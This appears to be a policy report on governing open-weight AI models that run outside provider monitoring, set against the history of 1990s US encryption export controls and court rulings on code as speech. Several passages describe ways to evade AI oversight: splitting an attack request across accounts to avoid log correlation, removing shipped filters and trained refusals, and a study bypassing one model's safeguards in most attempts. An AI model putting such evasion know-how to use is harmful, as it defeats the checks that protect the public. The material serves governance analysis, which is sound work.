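# Governing AI models that run outside any provider's monitoring

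## What is lost when a model leaves its provider's servers

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most people instead use a hosted model, which runs on servers whose operator receives every request and can refuse it. A local model runs on hardware the user controls, so no company sees what goes in or comes out. Most of what AI companies do against misuse, such as filtering requests and closing accounts, requires an operator that receives the requests. Governing local models means working out which safety measures still work without that operator, and how governments and developers could replace the rest.

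Models usually end up on private machines because their developers published them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download and freely modify. It avoids the term "open source" because many developers who call their models open withhold the training data or the full code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without the data, nobody can rebuild a model from scratch, but this hardly matters for controlling misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

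### One request, two routes

The developers of Firefox publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so someone who studies the fix can work out the flaw while users are still exposed to it. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, had a model called GLM-5.3 use this method to write working attacks for six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings.

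GLM-5.3 is a good test case because its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, both hosted the model and released its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai hosted the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which puts no limits on use. The model has 320 billion parameters, or weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

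To use a hosted model, a person first needs access from the provider. During the two weeks, Z.ai admitted only selected security partners. The American company Anthropic has a similar, ongoing restriction for its Claude models. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers of access since October 2026, asks applicants to verify their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic also checks some ordinary users. In April 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that the company had begun asking for a government photo ID and a live selfie in "a few use cases". These checks do not prove good intentions, but they link the request to a person. To run a model locally, a person downloads a file. A download site may ask for a name, but only the first downloader has to give one, and that person can pass the file on.

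On a provider's servers, the request next passes through filters. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are contained in the weights. A developer can ship a filter program alongside the model, and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), credits such programs with preventing accidents and stopping unsophisticated users. Other users can switch the filter off, and removing the trained refusals is often easy too.

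A patient attacker would request an attack in pieces, perhaps using one account to ask what a fix changed, a second to request a program that crashes the old version, and a third to get help with the last step. Each request looks like ordinary maintenance. A provider that keeps logs can connect accounts that share a payment card or a network address and read the requests together. When the model runs locally, a log exists only if the user keeps one, and the police see it only if they seize the machine. The public loses a chance to stop the attack, and it also loses the ability to count misuse, because nobody can count what nobody sees. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as proof of safety, and that warning applies especially to local use.

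If the provider concludes that a customer is misusing the model, it closes the account. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every breach of its terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so they are a poor measure of harmful use. They do show how widely a provider can cut off access by closing accounts, which it cannot do to people who run a model locally because they don't need an account.

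Finally, a provider can change or withdraw a model that runs on its servers. When it learns of a new trick for getting past its safeguards, it can block the trick for every customer. It can also switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to a model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred all users outside the United States, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Such an order cannot disable a copy on somebody's hard drive.

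A model hosted by its provider is not always safer than one run elsewhere, because the provider may filter badly or not at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

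Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, so not all users run the models at home. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such hosts, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. These hosts could filter and log like any other provider. But a customer whom one host turns away can go to another host or use a private machine, so the hosts' monitoring mainly catches people who do not try to avoid it.

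### How weights get out, and why they stay out

Open release is the most common way for weights to reach a user's machine, but weights can also leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. An intruder or an employee could also steal the weights of a model that its developer never meant to share. The result is similar to an open release, except that the developer has had no chance to prepare the model for it. A developer who expects only hosted use may rely on filters and accounts to prevent misuse and leave dangerous knowledge in the weights.

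A bank or ministry that cannot send its data outside may pay a developer for a licensed installation of the model on its own machines. The developer no longer sees the requests, but it knows who the customer is and can require it by contract to keep logs and control access. The customer's own administrators do the monitoring instead of the provider. The installation also adds another place from which someone can steal the model file.

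Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and Özcan and colleagues say the models have "no undo button". Copying costs almost nothing, and every copy works as well as the original without further contact with the developer. Licence terms offer little help because the developer has to find violators and then reach them in court. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's models had served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. AISI accepts that a developer cannot roll back a release but sees some value in stopping downloads, which slows the spread, and in offering a safer replacement, which makes the old model obsolete sooner.

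Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, safety tests also have to account for what could happen after release. A provider can later fix problems that testing missed in a hosted model, but not in copies of published weights. Meanwhile, methods of attacking the published model improve, and users can fine-tune it to add skills it lacked at release. AISI therefore wants auditors to have full access to the weights before release and to test the model after deliberately training it for harm.

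### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still ahead of open ones, and their lead is roughly how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available without monitoring. Estimates of the lead differ because they measure different things.

Epoch AI has the most explicit method for measuring how far open-weight models trail the leading models in general ability. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average. This test is lenient because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the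 recalculations. The gap grew to six months when Epoch required its best estimate for the open model to be strictly higher than for the leading model. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not release everything they have.

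*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day between releases, so measuring it at launch makes the open model look less far behind.

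For misuse, general ability matters less than particular skills. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate draws on two kinds of test, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first is a set of 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The second is a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. On the example AISI reports, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and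 they lack the active defenders of a real, well-guarded network.

Epoch's cyber index shows a lag at the upper end of that range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 171 for the best closed models, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

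A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, which is compatible with AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had ever recorded, and in July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had given a partial answer. It found that the open model matched Anthropic's June model on three new, better-defended cyber ranges, though neither finished the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

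All these figures describe the largest open models, which few people can run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Someone working alone on a home computer therefore has to use weaker models than the ones in these figures, unless they can pay for a server.

### What local running is good for, and what it adds to the danger

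The features that defeat monitoring are also the reasons why people want local models. A hospital or a law firm can keep everything it types inside the building. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which some safety research requires, including part of AISI's own. The user pays only for computing, although 27% of the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle, more than named anything else. A model on a phone can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf in a field with no signal. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) adds that companies value being able to modify a model while keeping proprietary data on systems they control. Local models also make users independent of the vendor. The order of June 2026 showed that a provider can withdraw a model, which gave every customer outside the United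 States a reason to want one that nobody can withdraw.

The benefits of a release should be weighed against its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already cause with other tools, such as search engines, textbooks, hosted models and open-weight models already in circulation. If a model provides only information that people could find in a library, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming.

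People who accept the definition still disagree about the baseline. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had come so close to the frontier that it no longer mattered whether Mythos was restricted. Yet a delay of a few months can be very valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were public. On this view, restriction gives defenders time, and its value depends on how many flaws they repair before comparable models are released.

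Each open release also raises the baseline for judging the next one. A developer can truthfully say that its new model adds little to last month's best open model, and another developer can say the same a month later. After a year of these small additions, the public has tools that no developer could have justified releasing all at once. An assessment that compares a model only with its nearest open rival will miss this cumulative increase.

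The marginal benefit of releasing a model should be weighed against what is lost. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source software developers should also have advanced defensive tools. A restricted programme can easily overlook these groups.

When a model runs outside its provider's servers, governance has to rely on other control points, which are places between training and harm where an identifiable party can refuse, record or screen. AISI's researchers rate curating training data and auditing with full access among the most important measures for open-weight models, and a developer has to do both before releasing the weights. The table also lists measures that apply during and after harm.

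| Control point | Who can act | What they can do | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Leave out dangerous material so that the model does not learn it | Lasts until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Weights | Developer | Train in safeguards that resist tampering; protect the file from theft | Safeguards last until someone removes them |
| Release | Developer, regulator | Audit first, release in stages, or keep the weights private | None |
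| Distribution | Download sites, courts | Stop downloads; trace modified copies | None, but further spread slows |
| Computing | Chip sellers, cloud companies | Check customers; refuse sales or rentals | Limits who can run or retrain large models |
| Means of harm | Software maintainers, DNA suppliers, banks, online platforms | Repair flaws; screen orders, payments and posts | Works whichever model the attacker used |
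| Liability of the user | Police, prosecutors, courts | Punish the user or award damages | Works after the fact, if someone can identify the user |

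## Encryption export controls in the United States, 1991 to 2000

The United States tried to limit the spread of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The government never seriously asked Congress to restrict encryption inside the country. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how it used export controls instead. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on which products could leave the country. Once a program was abroad, anyone could copy it and run it at home, so officials faced much the same difficulty as a government that wants to contain published model weights.

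### A licence for each customer

Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated most encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, and the licence named the product and the actual customer. Diffie and Landau give two reasons why this shut out most commercial trade. First, approval took weeks or months, often longer than companies allow for buying even a major system. Second, software makers sold through resellers, who might not know the final buyers or want to reveal them.

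The Commerce Department ran a milder system for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its officials considered whether foreign suppliers would replace American ones. Munitions law did not require this, so the State Department could block a sale even if the buyer could get an equally good product elsewhere.

Officials first tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This worked badly because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products could get faster export approval if they used one of two RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits.

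A bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2 to the power 40 possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Someone without the key can try them all. According to Diffie and Landau, a 1992 personal computer needed about a month to try every 40-bit key, which works out to roughly 420,000 keys a second. The table applies the same speed to longer keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one 1992 computer to try them all |
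|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

Many computers can share the work of searching for a 56-bit key, so such a key is less secure than it looks. It has 2 to the power 16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. If one computer can try every 40-bit key in a month, 65,536 of them can try every 56-bit key in the same time. Trying every 128-bit key in a month would take 2 to the power 88 computers, which nobody could assemble. For the user, encrypting with a long key takes hardly more computing than with a short one.

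Neither side can have liked the 40-bit limit. It gave messages a month of protection, which is too short for product plans or personnel records. But even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it. An interception device must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, so it cannot take a month to decrypt each one first. When few people encrypt, their messages stand out and the agency can record them all, but if many people did, it would run out of disk space.

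### PGP and the printed book

In January 1991, Senator Joe Biden added language to a draft anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could obtain the readable text of messages. The proposal failed, but it led Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, to finish Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) sooner. He released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail and files, later that year. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed.

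Zimmermann could legally give PGP to other Americans. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that PGP was uploaded only to sites in the United States, but foreign users obtained it anyway. In 1993 the US Customs Service opened an investigation, and a federal grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year on the case. The legal question was whether putting a program on an American site that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it.

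MIT Press then published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. The typeface was easy to scan, so a reader abroad could turn the pages back into a computer file and rebuild the program. The government did not challenge the book. In 1996 prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book contributed to that decision. A prosecutor would have had to explain why posting the text online was a crime when a publisher could ship the same text overseas on paper.

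Officials still treated printed code differently from code on disk. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. Karn sued, as did Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, who argued that requiring a license to export code violated their freedom of speech.

### The Clipper chip

While Customs investigated PGP, the White House tried to offer the public strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In 1992 AT&T had announced a telephone that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method that the government had approved in 1977. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the government's response as partly an effort to prevent a mass market in telephones that would obstruct wiretaps.

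In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a classified NSA algorithm that used 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Commerce Department's standards institute and one at the Treasury. With each encrypted call, the chip sent data that officials could use to find the right key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the call.

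Clipper was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of the devices to make them the standard. It asked for public comments, and two of the 320 it received were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. Critics did not trust the government with the keys, and companies disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could get around the block of data that gave officials access by trying many values, and still use the NSA's strong encryption. A user can similarly get around the filters shipped with a local AI model and still use the model.

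Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to Clipper. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin conclude that the flaw he found did not decide the fate of key escrow as a whole. In 2021 they interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including former officials, executives and campaigners, and none named the flaw as the deciding factor. Most pointed to the industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products if the American government could obtain the keys. Jarvis and Martin had approached 55 people, and those who agreed to talk may have wanted to defend their record. But their conclusion fits the dates, because the government kept promoting versions of key escrow until 1997. That year the European Commission rejected the idea and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it.

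The industry's argument got little scrutiny. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that companies could have stored the keys for products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities. The industry did not want to try this, and nobody would have trusted the NSA's view of the market.

### From the 56-bit window to the rules of January 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce's system was milder, but the president's order exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability, so the department could refuse a licence even when foreign companies sold comparable products. State Department staff moved to Commerce with the work, and the Justice Department gained a part in reviewing applications.

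The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) used export permission to revive key escrow under the name "key recovery". Key recovery would let officials read a user's data without the user's knowledge. Under the new rule, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. In 1997 and 1998, a company could also export 56-bit products if it submitted a plan to build or sell products with key recovery. This permission lasted six months, and the company could renew it only if it met the milestones in its plan.

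More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop key recovery, although some had little enthusiasm for it. Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance but attacked the policy in the *New York Times*. In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government stopped requiring a key recovery plan for the export of 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

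The United States also needed other countries to cooperate. In 1998 it persuaded the other members of the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum that coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from those controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits, but each member could still decide how to apply the agreement. European governments then learned more about ECHELON, an American-led surveillance network that intercepted commercial communications, and became keener on encryption that the Americans could not read.

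A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. In September 1999, as the bill moved toward a vote, the White House announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this gave companies much of what they wanted but left the administration in charge of the rules, which a new law would not have done.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. After a technical review, a company could sell products with keys of any length abroad to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers. It could start shipping if it heard nothing from the Bureau for 30 days. Companies could also sell products that qualified as "retail", such as ordinary operating systems, to foreign governments. Sales to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained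 forbidden.

Some encryption exports still required a licence. In fiscal year 2000, officials handled 1,094 applications for encryption licences, approved 842, denied nine and returned the rest without a decision, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The remaining controls focused on foreign governments and on equipment for large networks. Diffie and Landau note that national communication systems were the main target of American interception, so the government had given up control over sales to the customers that mattered least to it.

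### Evidence on what the controls achieved

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The council's panel reported in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that the export rules were holding back strong encryption inside the United States. It recommended that the government progressively relax the controls without abolishing them and let companies export DES products easily. Opponents of the controls had expected the panel to side with the administration. Thirteen of its sixteen members received security clearances, and many had worked for the government.

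The Commerce Department and the NSA published their own study the same year. They found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The second finding is useful evidence because the agencies ran the controls and had little reason to exaggerate the harm. They also noted that customers could not judge how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one because it was labeled as stronger.

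The most detailed count of foreign products came three years later, when *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms that the researchers classed as strong, such as Triple DES, which applies DES several times with different keys.

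The researchers, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, updated a survey that had run since 1993. They posted a request for information on specialist mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new information through web searches. The total had risen by 149 since December 1997, though some of that growth may reflect better searching. Mexico's count, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers discovered a single company, founded in 1996.

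Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which had a commercial interest in encryption. Neither fact makes the count wrong, and the researchers listed the products so that others could check them. A larger problem is that they counted products, not users. A program with ten customers counted as much as one with ten million, so the survey shows that strong encryption was available abroad but not how many people used it.

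The controls did move business abroad to one company in the survey, the German firm Brokat. Founded in 1994, Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American web browsers provided. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a committee that advised the US government. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the company had used it to win customers for its other software.

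### The mass market and the determined user

Writing for the think tank New America during a new dispute over police access to encrypted phones, Kehl and colleagues judged the controls a failure. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, PGP had spread around the world, and encryption became easier to write every year. They argued that by the late 1990s the controls did little to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad but continued to hurt American business.

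Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, yet they conclude that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. They give mainly commercial reasons. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Customers could not easily add strong security later, because security works best when engineers build it in from the start. A company could sell a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everyone else, but this was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, so the export rules limited strong encryption inside the United States even though no law restricted its use there.

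Crediting the controls with forty years of success is generous, because for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. The years after 1976 are a better test. That year Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Yet in 2000 only a tiny fraction of the world's communications was encrypted. Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to technical difficulty and weak demand, so the export rules were not the only cause.

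Much of the disagreement arises because Kehl and colleagues consider whether people abroad could get strong encryption, while Diffie and Landau consider whether ordinary products contained it. People abroad could get it, but most ordinary products did not include it. Kehl and colleagues accept the point about ordinary products, since they also describe companies selling weakened products in the United States.

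The officials whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed cared more about ordinary products than about PGP. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the government's committee on encryption, remembered PGP as "background noise" and saw commercial products as the real threat to intelligence gathering. PGP was so hard to use that few people used it. Baker recalled that the NSA would gladly have let amateurs and small companies write whatever encryption they liked if it could have kept every company with revenue above $10 million out of the field. The agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

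A control of this kind can be valuable or useless depending on its purpose. Suppose it keeps 95 people in 100 from encrypting their messages, and the other five include everyone with something serious to hide. An agency that collects intelligence in bulk can still read most of the traffic and knows which five people to watch, but the control doesn't help a detective who needs to read a message from one of those five.

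In public, the government justified its policy mainly by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, but these people had the strongest reasons to seek out encryption software such as PGP. The controls were much better suited to the NSA's work, which the government did not like to discuss. They harmed people who used whatever software came with their computer. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products.

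The same distinction matters for open-weight AI models. Some harms, such as fake nude images of classmates, grow with the number of casual users. A measure that makes the tools harder to find or use could reduce these harms even if determined people get around it. For a harm that one skilled attacker can cause alone, such as breaking into a hospital's network, the measure can at best give defenders some time. A control that relies on inconvenience can also fail quickly once somebody makes the tool easy to use.

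AI models are easier to control than encryption in one respect. Zimmermann could write PGP from published research, and it ran on an ordinary computer. Training a leading AI model takes far more money and computing power, so few organisations can do it, and a government that acts before release has fewer developers to deal with than the export officials had. After release, the only remaining advantage is that the largest models need expensive hardware to run.

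### The weak keys that stayed behind

The export rules still caused security problems fifteen years after the government relaxed them. Companies had built "export-grade" encryption into their products to comply with the old limits. Most engineers stopped using it after 2000, but many websites and devices still supported it.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which exploited leftover support for the weak encryption once used in exported software. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two sides agree on a method of encryption. An attacker on the network between them could interfere with this exchange and make a vulnerable browser accept a 512-bit key for RSA, a public-key method. The attacker could break that key within hours, then steal passwords and other personal data.

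The length of a 512-bit RSA key can't be compared directly with that of the 128-bit keys in the table, because mathematical shortcuts let an attacker break RSA without trying every possible key. Diffie and Landau equate an RSA key of about 650 bits with 64-bit ordinary encryption, so a 512-bit RSA key is weaker than 64-bit ordinary encryption.

Kehl and colleagues report that FREAK affected traffic between Android or Apple devices and hundreds of thousands or millions of websites. In May 2015 researchers found Logjam, a related attack that used a weakness in the web's standard security protocol to force connections down to export-grade keys. Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of the decision to split products into domestic and export versions. Engineers share some of the blame because they had years to remove support for export-grade keys. But they had added it only because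 of the export rules, and it exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

### Notification in place of a licence

Open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and modify, made the old licensing system especially hard to run. The system depended on a finished product from a manufacturer whom officials could identify and hold responsible, but open-source programs often came from loose groups of volunteers in several countries. If Americans published an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could add encryption to it. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged in 2001 that it could enforce controls on proprietary encryption more easily than on open-source encryption.

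Most software that is already public falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's export rules, under the "published" exclusion. In 1996 the government denied this exclusion to encryption software. The rules of January 2000 kept encryption under the EAR but replaced the licence requirement for most public source code with a notice. The publisher had to send the Bureau of Export Administration the code's web address, or a copy, by the time of publication, which the bureau estimated would take five minutes. The rules required no review or waiting period, and people who later used the code did not have to send a notice.

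The rules also barred anyone from knowingly sending the code to any of the seven embargoed countries. But posting it on a public website did not count as knowingly sending it there, and the publisher did not have to check who downloaded it. Without this provision, the embargo could have made open publication too risky even after the licence requirement ended.

The government learned from a notice what code existed and where to find it, but officials could not block publication or withdraw the code afterwards. Diffie and Landau doubted that the notice was much use even as a source of information, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. They also thought it might be an unconstitutional restriction on publishing. A similar duty for AI weights would give officials an early look at a new model if the developer had to send the notice some time before release, whereas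 the encryption rule allowed a publisher to send it just before publication.

In March 2021 the government dropped most of the notices too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) kept the notice requirement only for public source code that uses "non-standard cryptography". *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* explains that this generally means secret or proprietary methods that nobody has published and no recognised standards body has approved. The bureau expected its changes to cut e-mail notifications by 80%, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

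## Court rulings on code as speech and what they mean for model weights

Karn, Bernstein and Junger sued because the US government wanted them to get a licence before they put source code on a disk or a website. They relied on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. If publishing code is speech, the government needs much stronger reasons to restrict it than to restrict exports of machine tools. It would need equally strong reasons to require a licence for publishing model weights, if courts also treat weights as speech.

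### How courts judge a rule on publishing code

A judge first decides whether a rule restricts speech. The First Amendment protects paintings, music and some symbolic acts, such as burning a flag, as well as words. If a rule restricts no speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it, which it can nearly always give.

If the rule does restrict speech, how closely a court examines it depends largely on the government's purpose. Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government targets what the speech communicates. The government must then have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny when the government has some other aim and burdens speech only incidentally. The government then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, but it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive rule. It must still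 show that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it, as the Supreme Court held in a 1994 cable television case.

A licence is also a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before publishing. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. An official who can refuse permission can quietly punish critics, and people who need permission start to censor themselves. A licensing scheme can survive if it limits the official's discretion and includes three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The official must decide within a short, fixed time; a court must be able to review the decision promptly; and the government must go to court and prove its case to stop publication.

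Code is hard to fit into these tests because it both conveys ideas and makes machines do things. A compiler turns source code into object code, the 0s and 1s that a processor carries out but hardly anyone reads.

### Karn and Bernstein

The State Department let Karn export a cryptography textbook but treated a disk containing the book's source code as a munition. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk together with the programmers' comments. He then applied intermediate scrutiny, because the government was restricting the disk for its ability to encrypt and not for any idea in it. Karn objected that people abroad could already get the same encryption, but Richey declined to review the president's judgment on national security. In 1997 the appeals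 court sent the case back without ruling on the First Amendment, because the rules had moved to the Commerce Department. *Karn* has little force today because a district court's opinion does not bind other judges.

Later courts borrowed their reasoning from Bernstein's case. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export any of the three. It said the paper was exempt only after he sued.

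The district court ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 it held first that source code was speech, and later that the State Department's rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In 1997 it reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where a panel upheld the result 2–1 in May 1999.

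In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling a person anything. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it. She added that speech does not lose its protection because it has some practical function. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could require a license to speak once computers obeyed spoken commands, which she expected soon. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was also a weak example of dangerous software because he had left out an essential component, and the code could not encrypt anything as it stood.

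The licensing rules failed because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few procedural protections. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, and did not rule on object code. Judge Myron Bright joined her but accepted that the dissent had a valid point about what code does. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and could not read it. The rules also covered encryption hardware but did not cover printed code, which suggested to him that the government was controlling a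 tool. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work but kept them in force for everyone else.

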